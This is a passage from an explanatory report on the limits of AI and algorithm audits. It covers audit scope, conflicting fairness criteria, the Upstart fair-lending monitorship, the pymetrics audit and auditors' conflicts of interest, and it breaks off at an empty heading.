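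The students had also tested the model on other kinds of writing and published the results. On a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, its best accuracy was 74.5%. It correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written non-academic texts. According to the complaint, Workado took the 98.3% figure from the test on academic text and did no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers submitted. It also advertised the tool for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, although the training data came only from ChatGPT.

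Workado settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations. The final order, much like IntelliVision's, requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. It must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

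The Michigan researchers needed data from almost 40,000 hospitalisations to show that Epic's figures didn't apply to their hospital, but Workado could have found its problem by reading the rest of the model's published results. A buyer could avoid many such mistakes by asking what kind of cases an accuracy figure was measured on.

### Systems whose uses nobody can list

Both of these models were built for a single task, which makes an audit easier, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains. The developer of a task-specific model trains it to predict a known outcome, so an evaluator knows what to measure, which inputs to expect and how to repeat the test. Developers of a large language model mostly train it to predict missing words. The same model can then rank applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts or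 fix code, and the risks of these uses have little in common. Evaluators therefore test general abilities such as reasoning, but Wang and colleagues describe the link between these abilities and performance on real tasks as often tenuous.

An average over many uses can also hide a high error rate in one of them. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of a model that teachers use to plan lessons and programmers use to write software. Similarly, the chatbots' average accuracy on abortion law hid their poor results for North Dakota.

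Many of these uses also have no clear right answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, points out that an image classifier either names the correct category or doesn't, whereas the quality of a general-purpose system's output depends on context and partly on judgement. It concludes that each deployment must generate its own evidence under working conditions. This is demanding for a firm whose staff use one chatbot for fifty purposes, but it seems right for the few that affect someone's job or credit.

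Staff can also start using a system for purposes it wasn't audited for without anyone deciding that they should. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. People in the HR department use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. They still rank the candidates themselves, but the assistant may now influence who gets an interview, even though nobody tested it for hiring because the company didn't buy it as a hiring tool.

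Agents add a further difficulty because their owners can give them new tools after approval. Suppose a firm approves an agent that reads customers' files and drafts replies for staff to send. In tests, it sometimes mentions an internal risk flag in a draft, and staff delete the sentence. The firm later lets the agent send emails itself. The agent makes the same mistake as often as before, but now customers see the flag.

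The original tests couldn't have covered this combination. Five tools make 10 possible pairs and eight make 28, so even testing every original pair would cover only about a third of the new total. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper based on practitioners' experience, lists unauthorised transactions and unfinished workflows as examples of risks that a product can introduce but that its model's evaluation never measured. The permission limits a firm set at approval offer some protection, as long as adding a tool requires a new approval.

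### Stating the scope and testing locally

The cheapest remedy is for the audit report to state which uses it covers and which it doesn't. For the résumé tool, the auditor could write:

> This audit tested the system for ranking applicants for entry-level warehouse and shop jobs in Ohio, at the default settings, with a recruiter reading each ranking before any rejection. It did not cover office jobs, internal promotions, résumés in other languages, or automatic rejection.

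Listing excluded uses in the scope statement helps because a busy manager may not realise that "entry-level warehouse and shop jobs" leaves out promotions. The auditor should say which of these uses nobody tested and which the tool failed at, since a buyer might reasonably test the first kind but should avoid the second. A scope statement doesn't prevent anyone from using the tool for an excluded purpose, and it works only if the people who choose how to use the tool have read it.

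Local validation means testing the system on the deployer's own cases before relying on it. Wong and colleagues recommend it for sepsis models and note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without it. The insurer could run its fraud detector in the background for a few months while staff decide claims without seeing the alarms. Otherwise, the alarms could influence the decisions later used to check the detector's accuracy. The four health systems couldn't hide their sepsis alerts because they depended on them for patient care. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted some of the orders for antibiotics and cultures that counted towards a finding of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

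The main obstacle to testing a system for a new use is the number of cases needed. If 2% of insurance claims are fraudulent, 1,000 claims contain about 20 frauds, and a measured catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. With 5,000 claims and 100 frauds, the margin would fall to about 8 points, but someone would have to investigate the claims the detector cleared as well as those it flagged. A large insurer can do this, but a shop that hires 15 people a year has too few cases to test a hiring tool this way and would do better to stay within uses that the provider has tested on similar applicants.

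### Blocking and detecting other uses

A provider can build some of the audited scope into the product. The résumé tool could accept only vacancies in job categories that the auditor tested, and the employer could switch on another category after a local test. This is more reliable than a warning in a manual, but it is much harder to do for a general assistant, because résumés and requests to compare them are just text. The employer could block the assistant from opening its job applications folder, but staff could still paste in a résumé.

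Auditors can use logs to see what people do with a system. An auditor might read 500 requests from the HR department and find that 60 compare candidates, although the firm approved the assistant only for drafting and summaries. It makes sense to sample the departments where an unapproved use would matter most, because those 60 requests would be easy to miss among requests from the whole firm. Larger firms will want software to sort the requests, but Vadlamani and colleagues warn that automatic filtering adds its own errors to the audit.

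A new use appears in the logs only after it has begun, and the original provider may not have those logs. Schnurr notes that a company selling access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface may find it difficult or impossible to monitor how all its customers use it. The deployer is therefore usually best placed to notice a change of use, but it would also have to pay for the new tests.

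### When a new purpose makes the deployer a provider

Under the EU AI Act, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the system's provider, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. A company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on a general chatbot, even without changing the model, would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

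Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the original provider has to help by supplying technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. This help could be valuable, since Workado's customers would have benefited from knowing about the 53.2% figure. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this restriction would have all the duties of a provider but no right to this help. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the original provider might still owe some cooperation under the separate rule on suppliers' contracts.

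The rule works best when a firm makes a deliberate decision, as with the filtering tool. Schnurr thinks it is much less clear whether the HR staff who use a general assistant to compare CVs have changed its purpose. If they have, many ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems without knowing it. Otherwise, a firm could avoid the duties by never formally approving what its staff do every day. The rule fits agents even less well, because an agent might start sorting applicants as one step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment. Schnurr wants the EU's AI Office to issue guidance on both problems.

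### Should an audit cover misuse?

Providers can reasonably argue that an audit should cover only the intended use. Customers can use a product in more ways than any provider could afford to test. If providers had to answer for every use, they could never finish an audit, and careful providers would look no better than careless ones. Auditors are also being honest when they state a finding's scope clearly, since they claim nothing about other uses.

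The provider writes the description of the intended use, so it can give the auditor a narrow description and advertise a much broader one. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", even though it treats such misuse as outside the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May (Mayer Brown, 2026), and even the final guidelines will not be binding.

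This seems a sensible place to draw the line, although Vadlamani and colleagues are right that it can be hard to say what counts as use "within reason". Evidence of how customers use a tool can settle some cases. If 30 of the résumé tool's 200 customers use it to rank office staff, the provider can't plausibly call this unforeseeable, and it should either test the tool on office jobs or block them. A rare use can stay on the list of exclusions if it is harmless, but if it could lead to people losing their jobs, such as choosing whom to make redundant, the provider should at least add a technical block, even if no customer has tried it yet.

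## Can an audit decide whether a system is fair enough?

Suppose a lender uses a model to flag applicants who seem likely to default, and refuses everyone it flags. An auditor tests the model on 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, and knows which of them repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who defaulted | 500 | 300 |
| Defaulters flagged | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
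| Flags that were right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Reliable borrowers flagged by mistake | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |
| Borrowers not flagged | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

A credit manager could call this model fair because it catches the same share of defaulters in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. A borrower in group A who would repay could object that they are more than twice as likely to be refused as a similar borrower in group B. A regulator could divide group A's 50% approval rate by group B's 70%, get an impact ratio of 0.71, and start an investigation. All three have read the audit correctly but disagree about which numbers should be equal, so checking the numbers again won't settle the argument.

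### Why the criteria conflict

The lender might hope to fix this with a better-designed model that equalises everything. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this is usually impossible. Let p be a group's default rate, PPV the share of flags that are right, FNR the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR the share of reliable borrowers it flags by mistake. Then:

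> FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting flags. Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the mistaken flags, and dividing by 1 − p expresses them as a share of reliable borrowers. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 30%. For group B, it gives 0.43 × 0.43 × 0.7, or 13%. Only the first term differs, because it depends only on the default rate. If two groups have different default rates and flags are equally reliable in both, the model can't also have equal rates of both kinds of error, unless it never flags anyone by mistake.

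The lender can choose which measure to equalise. It could flag fewer people in group A until only 13% of reliable borrowers in that group were refused by mistake. But if 70% of the flags were still correct, the model would catch only 30% of that group's defaulters. Or the lender could flag more people in group B until 30% of its reliable borrowers were refused by mistake, as in group A. If the model still caught 70% of group B's defaulters, only half of its flags in that group would be correct.

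The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had the same structure. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in a Florida county, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. At the cut-offs in dispute, a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Because the groups reoffended at different rates, the tool's error rates had to differ between them. If the tool had missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, the formula implies that it would have wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about 1.6 times as often as White defendants.

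Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that of the people given a 20% risk of default, 20% do default. Defaulters should have the same average score in both groups, and so should reliable borrowers. Suppose defaulters average x and reliable borrowers average y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its default rate, so in the example:

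> 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5
>
> 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model predicts with certainty who will default. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal default rates. They can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of those cases. The result also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing the model with loan officers wouldn't avoid the conflict.

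These theorems don't justify every gap. If 90% of the flags in the example were right instead of 70%, and the model still caught 70% of defaulters, mistaken refusals would fall sharply, to about 8% of reliable borrowers in group A and 3% in group B, though the rates would still be unequal. The default rates may also partly reflect how lenders treated the groups in the past. For example, one group may have been charged higher interest, which made its loans harder to repay. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore ask whether another model could do the same job with a smaller gap.

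### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, a US company, allowed outsiders to look for such a model. Its software assesses personal loan applicants for banks, using their education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), published a small correspondence experiment. The group had requested quotes for a $30,000 loan to an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker and changed only the college. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University.

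Upstart replied that SBPC had collected its 26 quotes over two and a half months, and that changes to the model and to the credit report behind the quotes explained about half of the differences. SBPC disputed this. Relman Colfax, the monitor, set out both accounts without choosing between them in the first of its four public reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

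Upstart had been sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight bands, mainly by their students' average entrance test scores. More than 95% of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. After talks with SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, and questions from US senators, Upstart dropped the test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students counted, on average, the same as others. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results don't show whether these changes helped.

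On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) and the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC) agreed to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. Under LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, and promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. LDF and SBPC promised not to sue over the model while the agreement lasted. If one party broke the agreement, the others could end it but could not go to court to enforce it, with a minor exception for confidentiality.

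The monitor had much more than black-box access. Upstart had to supply the data, documents and technical information that the monitor reasonably needed for its tests, but no source code beyond that. The monitor's technical consultants built a replica of the model to try out changes, and planned to confirm promising results in Upstart's own systems. In return, the monitor could not publish Upstart's score on any test. Protecting confidential information also made the work much slower than a lender's internal testing.

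### What the monitor found

The monitor followed the three steps of US disparate-impact law. It asked whether the model disadvantaged a protected group, whether the model served a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need. It assumed that predicting default and early repayment was a legitimate need and focused on the other two questions.

Lenders don't usually know the race of people who apply for personal loans, so Upstart supplied estimates based on surnames and addresses. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) explains that someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being White counted as half a person in each group. Such estimates let an auditor include applicants who would otherwise be missing, but they add errors. New York City doesn't allow them in its hiring audits. Relman Colfax, the monitor, considered them too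 unreliable for American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants, and did not test how the model treated those groups.

Upstart's software predicts an applicant's risk, converts it into an interest rate, and refuses the applicant if the rate is above the lender's maximum. The same difference in predicted risk can therefore lead to unequal approvals at a bank with a low maximum and unequal interest rates at a bank with a high one. The monitor tested both approvals and rates, using one large bank's limits and setting the same loan amount and term for every applicant.

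For approvals, the monitor investigated any impact ratio below 0.90. It chose a stricter threshold than four-fifths partly because a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the effect more easily than an employer can change most hiring procedures. For prices, it divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation, and investigated any result above 0.30. It did not adjust either measure for credit history. Even if a lender has a good reason to use credit history, it may be able to find another measure that predicts default equally well and produces a smaller gap between groups.

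In early 2021 Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, though none of these gaps reached 0.30. In later data, up to early 2022, the approval ratio for Black applicants was again the only one below 0.90. The monitor treated this as a reason to look for alternatives, but stressed that it did not by itself show that Upstart had broken the law.

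The public can't tell whether the ratio was 0.89 or 0.60, because the agreement kept the figure confidential. The monitor also found price gaps, but they were too small to trigger its own rule. Upstart's head of government affairs made a broader claim in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), a joint statement, saying the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities".

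The monitor also checked whether any single input was acting as a stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no good evidence that one was. It couldn't rule out that the model combined several harmless inputs into a stand-in.

### How the search for an alternative worked

To find a less discriminatory alternative, the monitor's consultants removed different combinations of inputs from the model, adjusted the settings that control how it learns, and retrained it. They measured each new version's accuracy and gaps. They would recommend a version only if it was not meaningfully less accurate than the existing model and did not create a new gap for another group that crossed the thresholds.

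These rules also contained choices about fairness. In the monitor's hypothetical example, a new model raises the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group worse off would reject the model, but the monitor's rule could accept it because 0.98 is still well above 0.90.

The consultants measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which is lower for more accurate models. The score covers early repayment as well as default, since both affect what a lender earns. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two of the many alternatives the consultants found.

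| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either alternative because more people would have accepted loans, while the banks and investors that fund the loans would have earned less. But the profit estimates assume the existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, and the monitor had evidence that the model overestimated defaults. The estimates also leave out any profit from lending to reliable applicants the existing model rejected.

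To decide how much lost accuracy was acceptable, the monitor looked at how much the existing model's error score varied between samples of loans. It estimated that the average score had a standard error of 10 points, meaning about two-thirds of repeat tests would give an average within 10 points of the first. It treated any alternative within that range as comparable, which included Model 2 but not Model 4. Model 2 also predicted default alone practically as well as the existing model, which suggests that it would not have led more people into loans they couldn't repay.

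The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analyses were complete, so the recommendation would have applied to a model that Upstart no longer used. The monitor instead asked Upstart to search for alternatives to its current and future models in the same way, and to adopt any that met the same test.

### The impasse

Upstart accepted nearly everything else. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), it adopted the 0.90 threshold for starting a search and improved its search methods. But it refused to treat every model within the 10-point range as comparable, because it believed this would reduce accuracy too much.

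The monitor and Upstart compared models in different ways. Suppose a lender tests its model on five samples of loans and gets error scores of 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520. An alternative scores five points worse on every sample. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 7, so by the monitor's method the alternative's average of 505 is comparable. Upstart compares the two models on each sample separately, and by that method the alternative is clearly worse because its error is higher every time.

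Upstart argued that accuracy matters more to its business than to an ordinary bank's, because it depends on money from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to how well it predicts their returns. It also argued, reasonably, that comparing two models on the same loans is a better way to find out which is more accurate. Upstart usually requires an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model, so it would have seen a loss of 4.8 points as substantial.

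The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still be too small to matter. Upstart was willing to launch a model whose error score might easily turn out to be 10 points worse than expected, so it was hard for the company to argue that a likely loss of five points made an alternative unusable. In one experiment, an alternative scored 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It beat the original on two of five portions of the later loans. This evidence is useful but limited, because the consultants had to use a simplified model and chose which inputs to remove using data that included the later loans.

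The monitor's broader concern was that developers optimise a model for its accuracy score, so almost any fairer version will score slightly worse. A lender that adopts fairer versions only when they score at least as well may search carefully for years without adopting one. Stephen Hayes of Relman Colfax said in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* that a lender is "probably kidding" itself if it expects half a percentage point on a development test to decide whether it makes a profit. Upstart's Nat Hoopes responded in the same article that bank regulators had not signalled that they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default.

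The monitor was right that Upstart's comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is worth giving up. The monitor's range doesn't either, because its width depends partly on how many samples the tester uses. With the 15 or more samples that Upstart used, the range would have been about 5 points instead of 10, though the monitor thought 5 was probably too narrow because the samples overlapped. A 7-point loss would cost the banks the same amount with either range. A limit in terms of money or extra defaults would be easier to interpret, but someone would still have to choose it.

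Upstart also offered other ways to help disadvantaged applicants. It said it had developed its own technique for reducing gaps, which it planned to use mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not validate this technique. Upstart also proposed a special lending programme with lower rates, but LDF, SBPC and the monitor decided they couldn't collaborate on it or endorse it.

Upstart told American Banker that its model approves 116% more Black applicants than a traditional one does, at interest rates 36% lower. Even if this is right, it doesn't show whether the model is fair enough, because a model can be much fairer than traditional credit scoring and still less fair than another version of itself.

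The monitorship ended on 27 March 2024 without agreement. Upstart had promised in 2020 to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but the other parties could not enforce that promise in court.

### What criterion does the law supply?

The monitor based its standard on a prediction that a court might well consider a model like Model 2 good enough. It had to predict because, as its third report explains, neither courts nor agencies had decided how much accuracy a lender must give up for a smaller gap. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, said a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less harmful way. This told lenders to look for alternatives but left the meaning of "as well" open to dispute.

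Federal regulators have now withdrawn the disparate-impact standard for most consumer loans. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The CFPB then published a rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The rule also restricts special lending programmes of the kind Upstart had proposed, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

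The rule is the CFPB's reading of a law Congress wrote, and it is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. NCLC, a consumer law centre, argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent interpretation by Congress, courts and regulators. A lender that stops looking for alternatives therefore takes some legal risk, but less than in 2022.

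The position is different for home loans and jobs.

| Decision | Federal position on disparate impact |
|---|---|
| Personal loan | The CFPB's rule excludes it, but courts may disagree |
| Home loan | The Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 |
| Hiring | Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, but federal agencies have turned against enforcing it |

An agency can stop enforcing a law that Congress passed but can't repeal it, so an employer with a poor impact ratio can still face a lawsuit from rejected applicants. An auditor who measures the same gap in a personal loan model and a hiring tool may therefore need to give the lender and the employer quite different legal warnings.

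States have their own laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college in a way that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to test its models and improve its oversight of them. Because the case settled, no court decided how large a gap between groups would have been acceptable.

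California's Civil Rights Council has explained in more detail how an audit can count as evidence. Under its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, a court or agency considering a discrimination claim can take into account whether an employer tested its software for bias. It can also consider the quality, scope, results and date of the testing, and how the employer responded. A two-year-old audit of another version of a résumé tool would not help an employer much, and ignoring a large gap found in a recent audit could hurt its case. But the regulations do not set an impact ratio that makes a tool lawful. New York and Illinois also have rules on discriminatory hiring software, so an employer that recruits in several states may have to meet several standards with one tool.

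### Who should choose?

An auditor can apply a legal criterion where one exists. Where the law sets no criterion or only a vague one, the auditor can still measure the gaps in several ways, search for alternatives, and estimate the drawbacks of each. Model 2 would have given more loans to Black applicants but earned investors less expected profit, and no measurement can show which of these matters more.

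The firm could make that choice, since it understands its business and bears the losses, but it has a reason to set a low value on avoiding mistaken refusals because it doesn't suffer them. Regulators and legislators have a better claim to set a general limit, though they mostly haven't done so. In a third approach, Upstart negotiated with LDF and SBPC, organisations that represented borrowers. This produced much more public information than an ordinary internal audit, but it couldn't force a decision when the two sides disagreed.

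The parties' 2020 agreement defined a less discriminatory alternative as one that would "maintain the Model's predictiveness", without stating how much accuracy could be lost. If they had tried to agree on a figure then, they might have failed, but they would have discovered their disagreement before the monitor spent years searching for alternatives. An auditor who is asked to look for alternatives should get the client to set that figure first and report who set it.

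The auditor should also record what the firm did with the results. For an imaginary lender, the entry could read:

In January the credit committee decided to accept any fairer model that reduced expected profit by no more than 2%. In March the auditor presented a model that would raise the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.84 to 0.89 but reduce expected profit by an estimated 3%, so the committee kept the existing model.

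Someone who thinks the lender should have accepted the 3% loss can then raise that with the committee instead of arguing with the auditor about whether the model is "fair".

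## How far can the auditor be relied on?

The credit committee that turned down the fairer model also hired the auditor who recorded that decision. It pays the auditor and will choose next year's, so it could look for one who leaves such decisions out of the report. A client usually also sets the scope, supplies the data and controls publication, so an auditor can mislead readers even when every measurement is correct.

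Suppose the provider of the résumé tool knows from its own tests that the impact ratio for women is 0.88 for warehouse jobs, 0.86 for shop jobs and 0.71 for office jobs. It hires an auditor to test only warehouse and shop jobs, and the auditor confirms both ratios. The report is accurate and states its scope, but readers can't tell that the provider left out office jobs because it knew their ratio was low.

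A provider that controls which audits are published can make its tool look better than it is. Suppose a tool's true ratio is 0.78, and an audit of about 2,700 men and 2,700 women measures it with a standard error of 0.04. One audit has a 31% chance of finding a ratio of at least 0.80. If the provider commissions four audits on separate samples and publishes only the best, the chance rises to 1 − 0.69⁴, or 77%, even if all four auditors work honestly. A buyer therefore needs to know how many audits the provider commissioned and whether the auditor was free to publish.

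### The pymetrics audit

These problems can affect careful academic audits too. Pymetrics sold a hiring tool based on short computer games. An employer's successful staff played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played similarly. Pymetrics checked each model against the four-fifths rule for sex and race before an employer used it.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of that check. The auditors, from Northeastern University, could read the company's source code, which is much more than black-box access. The company largely passed the audit, which tested whether the software applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether the models used sex or race as an input, and whether an employee could bypass the check by mistake or on purpose.

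The audit did not test whether people who play the games like an employer's current staff are any better at the job, or how applicants with disabilities fared. pymetrics paid for the work, and four of the paper's eight authors were its employees.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) objected in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, where the paper was their main example of conflicted research that had passed peer review at a leading conference on fairness in computing. They pointed out that companies' funding of evaluations of their own products has long caused concern in medicine and public health. They wanted the conference to adopt a strict conflict-of-interest policy and refuse sponsorship from technology companies.

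Wilson and colleagues had answered part of this objection in their paper. They disclosed the arrangement and argued that companies need a reason to let outsiders in, so audits have to be practical and constructive as well as independent. Without the company's cooperation, Wilson's team could not have read its code.

The payment gives little reason to doubt the check of the code, because another programmer with the same access could repeat it. It is more likely to affect the choice of questions, since few companies will pay an outsider to find out whether their product works if the answer might be no. If the game doesn't work, a rejected applicant gains little from learning that it rejects men and women at similar rates.

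### What New York's auditors told researchers

New York City requires an independent auditor for hiring tools, but its law defines independence mainly as having no financial stake in the tool or the employer. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about how the requirement worked during the law's first six months. Most of the auditors among them liked the law's aims but didn't think it produced effective audits.

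Getting the data was a major obstacle. The law puts duties on the employer, but the provider often holds the records, so the auditor and the employer had to persuade the provider to release them. One auditor described the provider as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and providers also got in the way. Some clients gave full access only after the first results pointed to a problem, so a client whose first results looked good might never have had to hand over the rest.

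Auditors also had wide freedom to choose which records to analyse. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors who raised this said they would never do it, but a reader of the published ratio can't check. Another auditor described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the US population is split about evenly. If the client assigned gender labels without regard to whom the tool selected, the selection rates for men and women would be nearly equal whatever the tool did.

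The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried out the audit, some advised on how to reduce a gap, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Many combined several of these services. Two rejected the title because they thought an auditor should not give advice. Others saw no conflict, and one argued that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. Some employers had their own staff carry out early audits, on the grounds that another department counted as independent.

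Advice can improve an audit if the client's records are disorganized. But a firm that recommends a repair and then reports whether it worked has a conflict of interest. An employer can avoid this by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to test the tool. Audit firms have a financial reason to prefer doing both, however, as two interviewees found the wider advisory work more lucrative than helping with the audit itself.

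Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of these practices are. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. Some of the researchers had also commented on the draft rules alongside other civil society groups, so they were not neutral about the law. However, auditors have little to gain by admitting how easily someone could rig a result, which makes that part of the evidence more convincing.

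### A small market

Before their interviews, Groves and colleagues searched for public audits and found 19, five of them from providers that the law did not require to have an audit. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. One provider's choice of auditor can also determine what evidence many employers have, as the reports on HireVue's tools suggest.

All this suggests that the market has few paying clients and that losing one would hurt an auditor. Nobody can calculate each auditor's share, because the city keeps no register and employers may commission audits they never publish. Broader counts of the industry help little. The UK government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the country, but only 84 specialised in it, and the total includes sellers of software and training as well as auditors.

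More auditors would not necessarily mean stricter audits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers wanted a pass rather than an accurate test, and a provider that needs a good impact ratio for its marketing may likewise look for a lenient auditor.

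### Does it matter who pays?

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but independent repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

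The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for about half of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from the repeat measurements. The lesson also applies only partly to AI. Just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney, a second auditor could recalculate a tool's impact ratio from the employer's complete records and catch an auditor who had picked favourable rows. But repeating the calculation would not reveal that a provider had kept office jobs out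 of the audit from the start.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies pay their financial auditors too, and that arrangement has failed badly at times. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors under that law, but it bans auditors from selling certain other services to the public companies they audit, makes the lead audit partner step aside after five years, and has independent directors hire the auditor instead of managers.

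The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards and inspects auditors' work. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits, so the figure for all audits may be lower. Even so, the finding suggests that experienced professionals with detailed standards and a risk of being sued often do too little work. Nobody inspects AI auditors in this way, so a lack of reported failures among them is very weak evidence that their work is sound.

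Investors can also sue financial auditors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an auditor who certified false accounts in a company's share offering may have to compensate people who bought the shares. New York's hiring law, by contrast, places no duties on auditors themselves.

The comparison with financial auditing is weaker when it comes to what auditors check. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding when a sale counts as revenue, but there is no comparable agreement on what gap between groups is acceptable in a loan model. Last year's accounts also stay the same, whereas a provider may update its tool the day after the audit. A financial auditor can check the client's records against other people's, for example by writing to its bank to confirm a balance. With a hiring tool, applicants can confirm only the answer they received, and only the employer has a full record of how the tool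 ranked everyone.

### Which remedies would help?

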